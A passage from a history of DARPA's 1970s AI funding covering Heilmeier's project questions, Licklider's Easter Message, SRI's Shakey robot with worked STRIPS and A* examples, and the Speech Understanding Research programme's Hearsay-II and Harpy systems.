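According to the National Research Council, the two reviews led DARPA to move money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in particular, and into research aimed at specific missions. The Council relied mostly on published histories and interviews and used few of the agency's records, so its account of the shift is more reliable than its claim that the reviews caused it. The panel's work did inform Heilmeier, who was then the Pentagon official in charge of research on electronics, physical sciences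 and computers.

### Heilmeier's questions

Licklider came back to run the computing office in January 1974. For his first year he worked under Steven Lukasik, who was director until that December, according to DARPA's *Dr. Steven Lukasik* (2007). Heilmeier, an engineer who had developed liquid crystal displays at RCA Laboratories, then took over as director. He had left RCA partly because he found it too slow and bureaucratic. Most accounts date his start at DARPA to January 1975, though he remembered it as late 1974.

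In DARPA's *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), an interview for the agency's history, Heilmeier said that AI had "the right name" and some of the research was fine, but it "wasn't contributing to national security", and some of it was going to take a very long time. When he raised this, the researchers told him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money. He answered that they expected money without proposals and wrote no reports from which he could judge their progress.

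McCarthy recalled that Stanford seldom sent reports, which partly supports Heilmeier, but the complaint about proposals was unfair to Stanford, which had written a long one in 1969. Heilmeier was probably objecting to the lack of any explanation of what the Defense Department would get.

Heilmeier also objected to the idea behind the centres of excellence. He said some universities felt entitled to DARPA's support, but he wanted to pay for good ideas wherever they came from. He read every DARPA Order before signing it, which some earlier directors had stopped doing, and sent back comments.

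He and his staff agreed on a standard set of questions for every project, which they called "the Catechism". The questions are listed below as he gave them in 2007. Each has an invented answer to show how it worked, based on finding submarines by sonar, a problem he gave to AI researchers.

1. "What are you trying to do?" Recognise submarines from underwater sound. (Heilmeier did not allow jargon.)
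2. "How is it done today and what are the limitations of current practice?" Sailors study wavy lines on a paper chart, and only some of them can pick out a target.
3. "What's really new in your approach and why do you think it can succeed?" A program would apply the sailors' knowledge, much as DENDRAL applied the knowledge of chemists.
4. If the project succeeded "beyond your wildest dreams", then "what difference does it make to national security?" The Soviet Union has a very large submarine force.
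5. What are the risks, and "do you have a risk reduction plan?" The sailors may not be able to explain how they recognise a target, so the researchers should interview several of them before writing the program.
6. "How long is this going to take?" And, just as bluntly, "How much is it going to cost?"
7. "What are the midterm and final exams?" The program and the sailors could read the same charts, first a few easy ones and later a large set from real patrols.

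A proposal to study how people understand language, or how a computer might reason about everyday facts, could do well on the first three questions. The fourth would be harder to answer, and the researcher could not honestly give a date for the sixth. SHRDLU would have had the same problems. The questions favoured work with a known user and a testable result, though they did not rule out basic research.

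Heilmeier said he reached a compromise with the AI researchers in which they would work on some near-term problems and DARPA would keep funding basic research. Besides the sonar problem, he asked them for a program that could read Morse code and recognise the sender by their personal rhythm, or "fist". He thought they did "reasonably" well at both. The work also gave him something useful to report to Congress, where he had to fight for funding and some members preferred to spend research money on weapons that were nearly ready.

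### Licklider's Easter Message

Heilmeier was looking back after more than thirty years. Licklider's "Easter Message" is a better record of how the pressure felt at the time. Licklider began this long memorandum on Easter Sunday 1975 and sent it over the ARPANET on 2 April to recipients including McCarthy at Stanford, Newell at Carnegie Mellon, Patrick Winston at MIT and Nils Nilsson at SRI. He was certainly the author, since one copy in McCarthy's files names him as the sender and the memorandum discusses his plan to return to MIT that September.

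Licklider warned the laboratories that DARPA's management was turning away from basic research. It wanted solutions to particular military problems, preferably with a "buyer" in the armed services ready to take over the results. Heilmeier was pressing him to redirect the universities' AI work and was judging the office's programmes by asking other Pentagon offices for their opinions.

DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research, but most people at the Pentagon who were asked what the research had done for national defence answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Licklider's staff replied that AI research had produced push-down lists, interactive debugging and a large part of time-sharing, and that DENDRAL and MACSYMA performed as well as human experts. They also cited Lisp, a doubtful example because ARPA had not paid for its invention. These examples did not impress administrators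 who, as Licklider put it, really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

He set out Heilmeier's wishes for the computing office next to some of his own. Heilmeier wanted computers to:

- read Morse code through noise and other signals;
- pick out key words in speech, and understand speech if the military had a clear use for that;
- solve the Defense Department's "software problem", meaning the cost and unreliability of its programs;
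- improve command and control;
- help with sonar.

Licklider also wanted AI to serve defence. He wanted a system to guide poorly trained mechanics through the repair of complicated equipment, automatic interpretation of photographs, and computers that people could talk to naturally. He and Heilmeier disagreed mainly about when AI should be useful to the military. Licklider believed that large advances came from new methods, which might not be put to use for years. Heilmeier wanted to know who needed the work and would put up some money for it now.

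On the Monday after Easter, Licklider and his deputy, David Russell, met with Heilmeier for an hour and a half and received more definite instructions. DARPA would stop funding AI as open-ended research. It would redirect most of the work toward testing whether AI could meet real military needs, and it wanted the National Science Foundation or other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. Some contracts would get extensions of only about six months while this happened. The total budget for what the office now called "Intelligent Systems" would stay the same for the time being.

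Licklider considered resigning to fight the policy but thought that leaving suddenly would damage the programme. He proposed instead that the office build up an engineering side, with companies and military laboratories that would turn the universities' ideas into working systems. He joked that at the current rate a programming technique would take thirty years to get from Lisp to COBOL, the standard language of business computing, and he wanted to cut that to three. He also conceded that the critics were partly right, since the office had always had weak connections with the rest of the Defense Department and basic researchers probably did spend too much time addressing only one another.

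Some contractors were already thinking about practical uses. In *Control and Monitoring Systems Using Packet Technology*, presented at a meeting of the office's contractors in San Diego that March, Heart and Sher (1975) proposed using the ARPANET's methods to replace much of the wiring in aircraft, ships and buildings. Both worked at BBN, which had built part of the network. Finding practical uses was easier for them than for the AI laboratories because they had a finished technology to adapt.

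### Stanford's proposal of 1975

McCarthy's next proposal was one of the first to go through under the new policy. Two short messages from August 1975, filed together as Russell (1975), record DARPA's early reactions to it.

The message of 25 August contains most of the substance:

- **Total.** Stanford had asked for considerably more than DARPA had budgeted or had available. The message does not give the sum.
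- **"Terry's section".** This was presumably Terry Winograd's work on language. DARPA had already asked Stanford to make it more definite, and Stanford apparently had not.
- **Formal reasoning.** DARPA headquarters was unwilling "to spend so much" on it, because research on understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems".
- **Vision.** Stanford had reoriented this part of its work, and the change looked "very helpful".

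Russell signed the second message, two days later. It only acknowledged that the review had begun and that a final decision had to wait for a budget meeting with Heilmeier on 3 September. The surviving copy of the first message, of 25 August, does not name the sender, but Licklider probably wrote it. He is on its copy list, and he had also copied himself on the Easter Message. Russell copied himself on the message he signed but is not on the 25 August list. Licklider was in his last days in the job, and Russell succeeded him in September.

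The refusal to fund work on formal reasoning affected the core of McCarthy's research. He had wanted a program that reasoned in formal logic since he proposed the Advice Taker in 1958. Mathematical proofs were well suited to studying such reasoning because their rules are exact and anyone can check the result. But to a manager applying Heilmeier's questions, funding this work looked like funding mathematics.

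The judgement also depended on how the work was described. Stanford's 1969 proposal had included research on proving programs correct, which uses the same kind of logic. Reliable software was on Heilmeier's list, so McCarthy could argue that the work had military value. It is unclear whether he did so in 1975.

DARPA objected to the amount but did not reject the subject. McCarthy continued working with what he called the Formal Reasoning Group, which DARPA was still funding when Aspray interviewed him in 1989. Vision research changed more. In 1969 its aim had been a robot that could build castles out of blocks. The 25 August message does not specify the new direction, but automatic interpretation of photographs would have suited both Licklider and the armed services.

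In the 1960s, ARPA had always given McCarthy less than he asked for but had never told him what to leave out. In 1975, by contrast, DARPA commented on his proposal section by section and told him which part it thought was too expensive and why. It had also asked for changes before he submitted the proposal. Little of this would have been necessary if military needs had shaped Stanford's research all along.

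### Less money or more conditions?

McCarthy told Aspray that DARPA's doctrine fluctuated much more than the work it supported. The National Research Council similarly concluded that the flow of AI funds to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop or "even diminish much", although DARPA demanded more in return.

The available figures fit this view but do not prove it. The Council's yearly totals for federal AI spending begin only in 1984. Licklider's $50 million, spread over the roughly twelve years since the first AI contracts, averages a little over $4 million a year, with less early on and more later. He expected the AI budget for fiscal year 1976 to equal that for 1975. Congress had not cut the wider budget in 1970 either. When it relaxed the Mansfield Amendment, it authorised $452.8 million for research by the Defense Agencies, which included ARPA, up from $450.2 million the year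 before.

Basic research could still shrink while the total stayed level, because applied projects now had to come out of the same budget and high inflation in the mid-1970s reduced what it would buy. The effects varied widely between groups. Feigenbaum gained, because the office was joining his project to interpret sonar signals. SRI lost its money for robots, and DARPA ended its speech programme in 1976 without funding the planned second stage. In his interview with Norberg, Newell discussed Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, particularly speech recognition. McCarthy's remark fairly describes his own laboratory, but Nilsson's group at SRI would have had reason to disagree.

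The Mansfield Amendment probably gets too much of the blame for the demand for military relevance. ARPA passed all of its projects under the strict version, which lasted less than a year. In the Easter Message, Licklider attributed the pressure to Heilmeier and to complaints from other Pentagon offices, and did not mention the amendment. Congress still mattered. Licklider expected DARPA to defer some of its basic research money, possibly as a hedge against congressional cuts, and he knew of an influential committee aide who opposed research on automatic programming. The amendment had also got ARPA into the habit of writing down a military reason for everything. But a director who shared Licklider's views could have written those reasons and left the research unchanged, as ARPA had done in 1970.

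Heilmeier decided in August 1977 to move to industry, according to an interview his successor, Robert Fossum, gave to DARPA. Heilmeier had spent much of his time on a short list of projects he called "silver bullets", especially the first stealth aircraft. When an interviewer asked him in 2007 whether he had any regrets, he said there may have been things he should have spent more time on, and gave computer science as an example.

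## Shakey, the robot built at SRI, 1966–1972

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built with ARPA funding between 1966 and 1972. It could find its way through a few rooms, push large blocks around and plan the order of its actions. SRI had offered the Pentagon a machine for military reconnaissance, and Shakey never came close to being one. But the planner STRIPS and the search method A*, which the team developed during the project, had a long influence on later software.

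### What SRI promised

SRI was a contract research institute in Menlo Park, separate from McCarthy's laboratory at the university. In April 1964 Charles Rosen's group, which was still building neural networks for the Army, helped write a proposal to the Pentagon's directorate of research and engineering. Nilsson (1964), in *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)*, sorted possible tasks for machines into three groups. Machines could already do the easiest, such as flying a drone on a set course, or soon would. The hardest, such as writing poetry or running a company, would need a later generation of machines. SRI proposed to work on the tasks in between, which included championship chess, traffic control for a whole city, and "tank-like patrol vehicles" that would gather information "in a hostile and changing environment".

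The plan had three phases. SRI would first spend three years on basic research and demonstrate intelligent behaviour in laboratory apparatus. It would then choose and simulate one or more large applications, and finally build a prototype. Nilsson did not estimate how long the last two phases would take.

Peter Hart, one of the project's leaders, describes a second proposal, from 1965, in *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017). It offered automata for "reconnaissance applications", but according to Hart, Rosen's real motive was to combine all the branches of AI in one machine for the first time. At a ceremony reported in IEEE Spectrum's *SRI's Pioneering Mobile Robot Shakey Honored as IEEE Milestone*, Nilsson said of the military side that "someone had in mind dropping the robot on a road in China" to count tanks.

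The goal became more general once the work began. The project's first report, from 1966, called for an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments", solve problems that nobody had fully specified, and improve with training. Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), which reprints this passage and long extracts from the later reports, credits Ruth Davis, a senior official in the Pentagon's research directorate, with starting the project.

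ARPA funded Shakey through a series of contracts with the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, NASA and the Army Research Office. *Research on Intelligent Automata* (Nilsson, 1970) lists one for $492,677 that expired in November 1969. NASA also sponsored the work for a time, and *An Experimental Mobile Automaton* (Rosen, 1970) acknowledges it alongside ARPA.

### The robot and its rooms

The group decided at the start to keep the mechanics simple. Shakey had no arm, because programming even a plain vehicle was hard enough. It also had no onboard computer. The 1966 report predicted that a small enough computer would eventually become available, and until then a large one could control the robot by radio.

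Shakey was a platform three feet long and two feet wide with a rack of electronics on top. A movable head above the rack, about four feet from the floor, held a television camera and a range finder. Two motors turned the drive wheels in steps that each moved the robot 1/32 of an inch. Switches with long wire whiskers stopped it when it touched something, and it had a bar for pushing objects. On its first rubber wheels, the robot rocked for about two seconds after moving. This was too long to wait before every picture, so the engineers stiffened the drive wheels and put metal rims on the others.

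SRI completed two versions of the system. The first, in 1969, used a time-shared SDS-940 computer, and FORTRAN routines controlled most of the robot's movements. For the second, in 1971, the group changed little on the robot but rewrote much of the software for a PDP-10, using Lisp as the main language.

The second version of Shakey worked in six rooms and a hallway, which held a few large boxes and wedges. SRI painted the objects plain red, grey or white so that the camera could tell one face from another. Black would have given stronger contrast but reflected too little light for the range finder. Dark baseboards marked where the floor met the wall, and evenly spaced overhead lights minimized shadows.

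The simplest Lisp commands, such as ROLL and TILT, worked the motors. Above them were routines for common tasks, which the programmers wrote as tables of conditions and actions. This is the table for going through a door, in ordinary words:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The robot is in front of the door, and the door is open | Go through |
| The robot is near the door, and the door is open | Line up with the door |
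| The robot is near the door, and may or may not be able to get through | Take a picture of the door |
| The door is closed | Stop and report failure |
| None of the above | Go to a point near the door |

The computer went down the table to the first condition that was true, carried out its action, and started again from the top. If the robot ended up slightly to one side of the door, the first condition was false and the second was true, so it lined up again. The programmers did not have to write a separate instruction for each thing that might go wrong. Newell's production systems at Carnegie worked in a similar way.

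### How STRIPS made a plan

Each of these routines did only one job. To combine them, Richard Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. It used means–ends analysis, taken from Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, and a theorem prover based on Robinson's resolution method.

STRIPS used a description of the world made up of logical statements. In an example that Nilsson reprinted, the robot is in room R1, a box is in room R2, and a door, D1, connects the two rooms. Without a third room that plays no part in the plan, the description is:

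```
INROOM(ROBOT, R1)
INROOM(BOX1, R2)
BOX(BOX1)
CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2)
```

There is also a general rule that a door leading from one room to another leads back. The task is to get a box into R1.

STRIPS had a description of every action the robot could take, called an operator. The *preconditions* are what must be true before the action. The *delete list* contains the statements that the action makes false, and the *add list* contains those it makes true. The example needs two operators:

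```
GOTHRU(door, from, to)
  Preconditions: INROOM(ROBOT, from)
                 CONNECTS(door, from, to)
  Delete list:   INROOM(ROBOT, any room)
  Add list:      INROOM(ROBOT, to)

PUSHTHRU(object, door, from, to)
  Preconditions: INROOM(object, from)
                 INROOM(ROBOT, from)
                 CONNECTS(door, from, to)
  Delete list:   INROOM(ROBOT, any room)
                 INROOM(object, any room)
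  Add list:      INROOM(ROBOT, to)
                 INROOM(object, to)
```

STRIPS worked backwards from the goal:

1. It tried to prove from the description that there was a box in R1. The proof failed, because the only box was in R2.
2. It looked for an operator that would add the missing statement, INROOM(BOX1, R1). PUSHTHRU would do so if the robot pushed BOX1 into R1.
3. The preconditions of that push became the new goal. The box was in R2 and D1 led from there to R1, so the only thing missing was INROOM(ROBOT, R2).
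4. GOTHRU would add that statement. Its own preconditions were already true, because the robot was in R1 and D1 led to R2. STRIPS therefore applied GOTHRU to the description.
5. The preconditions for the push were now true as well. STRIPS applied PUSHTHRU and could then prove the original goal.

The description changed as follows:

| At the start | After GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2) | After PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) |
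|---|---|---|
| INROOM(ROBOT, R1) | INROOM(ROBOT, R2) | INROOM(ROBOT, R1) |
| INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R2) | INROOM(BOX1, R1) |
| BOX(BOX1) | BOX(BOX1) | BOX(BOX1) |
| CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) | CONNECTS(D1, R1, R2) |

All of this happened before the robot moved. In larger problems, several operators might look useful at each point, and STRIPS had to search through the alternatives.

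With add and delete lists, programmers no longer had to state in logic what each action left unchanged. They had needed to do this for the 1969 system, which made its high-level plans entirely by proving theorems. One axiom, for example, said that an object stays where it is when the robot pushes a different object. A robot with many actions and many kinds of facts would need a great number of such axioms, which AI researchers call the frame problem. In STRIPS, a statement stayed in the description unless an action deleted it. GOTHRU did not delete the statement that the box was in R2, so that statement remained.

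### A* and the shortest route

Shakey also needed to get around obstacles within a room. For the first version, Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael devised a search method called A*. The computer marked points near the corners of the obstacles and looked for the shortest route made of straight lines between these points. For each point it reached, it added the length of the path so far to an estimate of the distance left, then continued from the point with the lowest total.

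Suppose one point is 3 feet from the start and 9 feet from the goal in a straight line, and another is 5 feet from the start and 5 feet from the goal. The totals are 12 and 10, so the search continues from the second point. A straight line is never longer than the real route, so this estimate is never too high. The three proved that under this condition A* always finds the shortest route and considers as few alternatives as possible.

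The most prestigious journals rejected the paper, and a less prominent one published it in 1968. Hart suspected that the editors had sent it to mathematicians, who were not interested in proofs about networks with a finite number of points.

The 1971 system used a different method to find a path around obstacles. It chose the path with the fewest straight legs, even if another was shorter, because each extra leg took more time to compute and carry out.

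### What Shakey could do

By 1969 Shakey could push three objects to the same place. For the main demonstration of the second version, SRI described two tasks in a report and later carried them out and filmed them.

In the first task, a user typed an English sentence telling Shakey to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS produced a plan with five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box into place. The researchers then put an extra box in front of the second door. Shakey detected the obstacle with its camera, and the program named it BOX3 and added it to the description of the world.

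Shakey could recover because STRIPS had stored the plan in a general form, with variables in place of particular rooms and doors. PLANEX, the program that supervised the robot's actions, filled in the room with the PDP-10 instead and sent Shakey through it. PLANEX checked the plan against the description after every step, so it could repeat a failed step or skip one that was no longer needed.

The second task was to move BOX3 away from the door. STRIPS reused the first four steps of the stored plan as if they were a single action, which SRI described as a form of learning. A general plan of this kind for pushing two objects to two places could end with one box in both places at once if the same box was used for both objects, so the researchers added a condition that the objects must be different.

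All of this was very slow. In *Shakey the robot*, a picture caption from his book on robots, Moravec (1998) wrote that Shakey could make and carry out such a plan over a period of hours "on a very good day". Feigenbaum, who was not on the project, guessed that the robot probably never travelled a total of one kilometre in its working life.

Vision was the weakest part, and in one report the group called its progress towards general vision "very small indeed". The group had intended to use existing methods and do little research on vision, but found hardly any it could use. One program looked for changes in brightness on the floor ahead to check that the path was clear. When the camera pointed steeply down, it registered the texture of the floor tiles as obstacles. The researchers could fix that by ignoring very short edges, but shadows and reflections still caused false alarms. Errors in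 Shakey's estimate of its position also built up as it moved, and it had to stop and take pictures of corners or door frames to correct them.

Shakey also depended on information supplied by the researchers. Its description of the world began with 170 statements, including the positions of the walls and doors, and it treated its information about the contents of every room except one as complete. A robot counting tanks on a road would not have had such a list or baseboards.

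### How the project ended

Some military visitors had practical uses in mind for Shakey, and Hart remembered a general asking, "Can you mount a 36-inch blade on that?" The project ended in 1972. Hart said the team still had exciting ideas to pursue but "the funding climate had changed". Feigenbaum said that DARPA's support for AI had swung away from robots towards speech understanding and programs based on expert knowledge. According to the National Research Council, SRI drew substantial criticism despite its real achievements because its sponsor's expectations changed.

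Shakey ended in 1972, which does not fit the best-known causes of DARPA's turn to applied work. The strict version of the Mansfield Amendment had already lapsed. Lighthill's survey and Heilmeier's appointment came later, so they cannot explain why Shakey stopped, though they may have kept robotics from recovering at SRI. Roberts was still running the computing office in 1972 and already had to defend its separate budget line for AI.

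Brachman, Gunning and Burke (2020) give a more technical reason in *DARPA's Impact on AI*. They write that DARPA tried to build complete intelligent systems in the 1960s, realised how hard this was, and retreated to separate problems such as vision, speech and planning. This explanation fits Shakey well, since Rosen's main purpose had been to combine such abilities in one system. However, they do not date the decision, and their article is partly an argument for trying again.

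ARPA continued to fund AI research at SRI after the robot project ended. Raphael acknowledged an ARPA contract in a February 1972 lecture, *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972). *Artificial Intelligence—Research and Applications*, a progress report by Nilsson, Brain and colleagues (1974), shows that the same contract was still funding AI research there in March 1974. Feigenbaum said that SRI went on to do world-class work on speech and on knowledge-based programs.

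Some of the vision research also continued, but for a different purpose. *Interactive Aids For Cartography and Photo Interpretation* (Barrow, 1977) reports that SRI moved its DARPA-funded vision work to making maps and interpreting photographs between October 1975 and April 1976. The researchers first had to learn how people did these jobs. Interpreting photographs was closer to practical reconnaissance than anything Shakey had done.

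### A military failure with useful methods

Shakey failed as a military project. Under the 1964 plan, SRI was to finish its basic research in three years and then choose an application. After six years it still had only a laboratory demonstration. The Computer History Museum calls the robot "not a practical tool", and Hart admitted that neither the machine nor its software had reached the level the group first hoped for.

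The methods developed for Shakey did much better. Kuipers and colleagues report that most map route-finding programs and many video games use some version of A*, and that the Mars rover Curiosity plans its path with a descendant of it. Robohub's *Shakey is first robot to receive IEEE Milestone award* counts 460 American patents that refer to A*. Nilsson already considered the STRIPS program out of date in 1984, but most later planners, including one that scheduled production at an Australian brewery, kept its way of describing actions. Hart and Richard Duda also improved the Hough transform, a method for finding lines in pictures that cars now use to detect lane markings. Much of this history comes from the people who built Shakey, but the patents and later programs are evidence that does not rely on their memories.

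ARPA could have known some of this in 1972. The proof about A* applied to any network of points and distances, so a careful reader could have seen uses beyond robots. The STRIPS operators could describe almost any kind of action. But journal reviewers, who had more time to study A* than an ARPA official did, had missed its importance. Many of the later uses needed technology that did not yet exist, such as digital road maps and cheap cameras in cars. Hart thought that nobody in 1972 could have anticipated the effects. An official could reasonably have concluded that the project was producing good research and that a reconnaissance robot was still a long way off.

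SRI published A* in 1968, STRIPS in 1971 and the line-finding method in January 1972, so ARPA had already paid for all three when the project ended. Their later success is a good argument for the money ARPA spent on Shakey, but it does not show that ending the project was a mistake.

The better argument for continuing is that few others went on to combine planning with robotics. In 1993 a large Japanese company asked Feigenbaum to evaluate a humanoid robot it had been developing for several years. The robot could walk and climb stairs, but it could not solve problems or pursue a goal, which Feigenbaum blamed on the project having no one trained in AI. One company's robot is weak evidence, though, and SRI might not have solved the vision problem even with several more years of funding.

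## The Speech Understanding Research programme, 1971–1976

The Speech Understanding Research programme was ARPA's first large AI programme with a numerical target. From 1971 to 1976 it funded systems meant to understand spoken requests from a 1,000-word vocabulary and misinterpret fewer than one in ten. One system, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, arguably met the target, but DARPA declined to fund the second five years that Lawrence Roberts had planned when he started the programme.

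### A smaller target than Roberts wanted

In 1970 a computer could recognise a few hundred words if the speaker trained it first and paused after each word. People do not normally pause between words, which makes it hard to tell where one ends and the next begins. Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand connected speech from anyone, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

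A National Academy of Sciences committee under J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories advised against the project. Bell had worked on speech recognition since the 1950s, and according to the National Research Council, Pierce had already complained in a published letter about the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed in such systems. Roberts had another advisory group, which Allen Newell led and which included J.C.R. Licklider. It supported the idea but cut the vocabulary to a tenth. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, give the full specification of 1971:

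| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, from many cooperative speakers of General American |
| Conditions | A quiet room and a good microphone |
| Adjustment | Slight tuning of the system for each speaker, and only natural adaptation by the speaker |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words, slightly selected |
| Language | A highly artificial grammar and a highly constrained task |
| Interaction | "Graceful" |
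| Errors | Less than 10 per cent semantic error |
| Computing time | A few times real time on a machine that carries out 100 million instructions a second |
| Date | 1976, "with a moderate chance of success" |

A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker wants, so a sentence counts as correct if the system gets a word wrong but still produces the right database query. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Raj Reddy, who led the speech research at Carnegie Mellon, put the limit on computing time at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

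Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, more than twice the annual amount McCarthy's entire laboratory had requested in 1969. *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (Breaux, Curran and Huff, 1977) records a DARPA officer at a military conference naming five main contractors: BBN, Carnegie Mellon, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, System Development Corporation (SDC) and SRI. Four others did specialist work: Haskins Laboratories, the Speech Communications Research Laboratory, Univac and the University of California at Berkeley.

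### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Reddy's group expected to make mistakes, so it built a series of systems and planned to throw most of them away. Hearsay-I was running by June 1972. One of its tasks was to understand spoken chess moves, for which it used the position on the board to rule out interpretations that made no sense. It got 21 per cent of chess sentences wrong, and an average of 69 per cent wrong over a wider range of tasks.

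Its successor, Hearsay-II, answered questions about a collection of AI abstracts, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" The designers put each kind of knowledge, for example about syllables, words or grammar, into a separate program called a knowledge source. These programs communicated through a shared store called the blackboard rather than by calling one another. Each could read the existing hypotheses about the sentence there and write new ones. A hypothesis might be that the word "any" occurred between two particular moments, with a rating of 65 out of 100. Like one of Newell's productions, a knowledge source had a condition and an action, and a scheduler chose the most worthwhile action to carry out next.

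Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. In outline:

1. One knowledge source divided the sound into short segments and compared each with 98 templates of speech sounds. Others used the results to propose syllables and then words. They typically found about 50 possible words for each syllable.
2. Another looked for words that might belong together. This produced four starting phrases: "are" at the beginning, "and Feldman" at the end, and two wrong ones, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin".
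3. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are". The sound ruled out 277 of them. "Reddy" had the highest rating of the rest, at 85, while the correct word, "any", had only 65.
4. The scheduler switched to the end of the sentence. The best match before "and Feldman" was "Feigenbaum". The system then added "by" in front of that, and "any" in front of "by".
5. "Any" now connected the beginning of the sentence to the end, so the system joined the two parts into a complete question with a rating of 85.
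6. It tried some alternatives, including "Are Reddy cited by", found nothing better and stopped.

The system therefore recovered the right word even though a wrong one fitted the sound better. The main attraction of the blackboard was that evidence from one part of a sentence could correct a mistake in another. But the system needed a great deal of computing to decide what to do next.

### Harpy and its network

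Harpy, by Bruce Lowerre and Reddy, did most of this work before anyone spoke. A compiler combined the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and rules about how words run together into a single network, in which each path was one way of saying one permitted sentence. To understand a request, Harpy only had to find the path that best matched the sound.

A toy grammar of the kind Lowerre used has six sentences:

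```
please -> help -> me or us
please -> show -> me or us -> everything or something
```

Suppose someone says "please show us something". In this simplified example, each step through the network is a whole word, and each word has a penalty for how badly it matches the sound. The penalties are invented. Harpy adds them along each path and drops any path whose total is more than 4 points worse than the best.

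| Word heard | Totals so far | Paths dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | please: 1 | None |
| 2 | please help: 1 + 3 = 4<br>please show: 1 + 4 = 5 | None |
| 3 | please help us: 4 + 1 = 5<br>please show us: 5 + 1 = 6<br>please help me: 4 + 6 = 10<br>please show me: 5 + 6 = 11 | Both paths ending in "me" |
| 4 | please show us something: 6 + 2 = 8<br>please show us everything: 6 + 7 = 13 | "please show us everything", and "please help us", which has no fourth word |

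After the second word, the wrong path was ahead, so a program that kept only the best path would have dropped "show" and never recovered. Keeping every path would have found the answer, but very slowly in a large network. Harpy used beam search, which kept the best path and its close competitors. The search widened automatically when the sound was unclear and many paths had similar totals, and narrowed when one path was well ahead.

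Harpy's actual network used individual speech sounds instead of whole words. For the 1,011-word language it had 15,000 points, and a PDP-10 took 13 hours to compile it. Once the network was compiled, Harpy typically had to compare only about 3 per cent of the points with the spoken input.

### The results of September 1976

The best comparison of the final systems comes from a survey by Wayne Lea, which Erman and colleagues reproduce. The "choice of next word" in the table is the average number of words that the grammar allowed at each point, so a higher number means a harder language. Computing time is in millions of instructions for each second of speech.

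| System | Vocabulary | Choice of next word | Test sentences | Semantic error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Target* | *1,000* | *Not specified* | *Not specified* | *Under 10%* | *About 300* |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 22 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 76% | 92 |

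Hearsay-II has two error rates because Carnegie Mellon tested it with two grammars. The lower rate, 9 per cent, represents only two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have put the system over the limit. In a larger trial of about 100 sentences, which the group had also used for training, Reddy reported a semantic error rate of 16 per cent with the easier grammar.

Hearsay-II was the version of Hearsay demonstrated at the end of the programme, and Erman and colleagues describe its September 1976 version in detail. The National Research Council mistakenly names Hearsay-I, which dates from 1972. SDC tested a system of its own, with poor results, while SRI's part of a joint system with SDC ran with a simulated word recogniser. The Council reports that the joint system was never tested, which is true only of SRI's part.

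HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", resembled Hearsay-II in many ways, but its task was travel planning and its grammar was much freer. BBN also did not tune it to individual speakers. Its 56 per cent error rate is therefore not directly comparable with Harpy's 5 per cent.

Harpy and Hearsay-II can be compared directly, since they had the same task and test data. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, gave three reasons for Harpy's better accuracy. Harpy was fast enough to pursue doubtful search paths for longer. It had better rules for how neighbouring words affect each other's pronunciation. It had also been tested and adjusted far more, whereas the Hearsay-II team had put together its final set of knowledge sources only in August 1976. Only the first reason had much to do with the basic design.

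Erman and colleagues still expected the blackboard to be more useful for problems with many kinds of knowledge, because Harpy's network grew very large as the language became more complex. Other researchers soon used blackboards to interpret images and determine protein structures. Feigenbaum and Penny Nii used one for Heilmeier's sonar problem.

### Why DARPA did not continue

Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true "on time and within budget". The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), likewise concluded that the programme had shown speech understanding to be feasible, and reported that Harpy got 91 per cent of sentences right. But both judgements came from people with a stake in the result, and Newell, who had led the group that set the target, was Reddy's colleague at Carnegie Mellon.

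Some researchers and DARPA managers thought the programme had failed, partly because nobody had settled the details of the tests in 1971. The specification called for "many" speakers, and Harpy's test had three men and two women, each of whom first read 20 training sentences. It also called for a "highly artificial" grammar but did not define how artificial. This mattered because Hearsay-II's error rate nearly tripled when the average number of possible next words rose from 33 to 46. The rules allowed Carnegie Mellon to choose an easy language and BBN a hard one.

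On a fair reading, Harpy met the target. Counting five speakers as "many" is generous, but the group that wrote the specification had asked for an artificial language, and Harpy's error rate and computing time were both well within the limits. On the hypothetical machine in the specification, Harpy would have processed speech more than three times as fast as people produced it. It also ran faster than real time for several tasks on C.mmp, the multiprocessor whose construction had annoyed Roberts.

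The better explanation for DARPA's decision is that by 1976 the target had little to do with what the agency wanted. Licklider later said that the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced an impressive device. He had left DARPA a year before the final tests, so he did not witness the decision, but his account fits what he wrote while he was there. In April 1975 he reported that Heilmeier had been "very cool" towards speech understanding and had only just begun to accept it, on condition that the military had a clear use for it.

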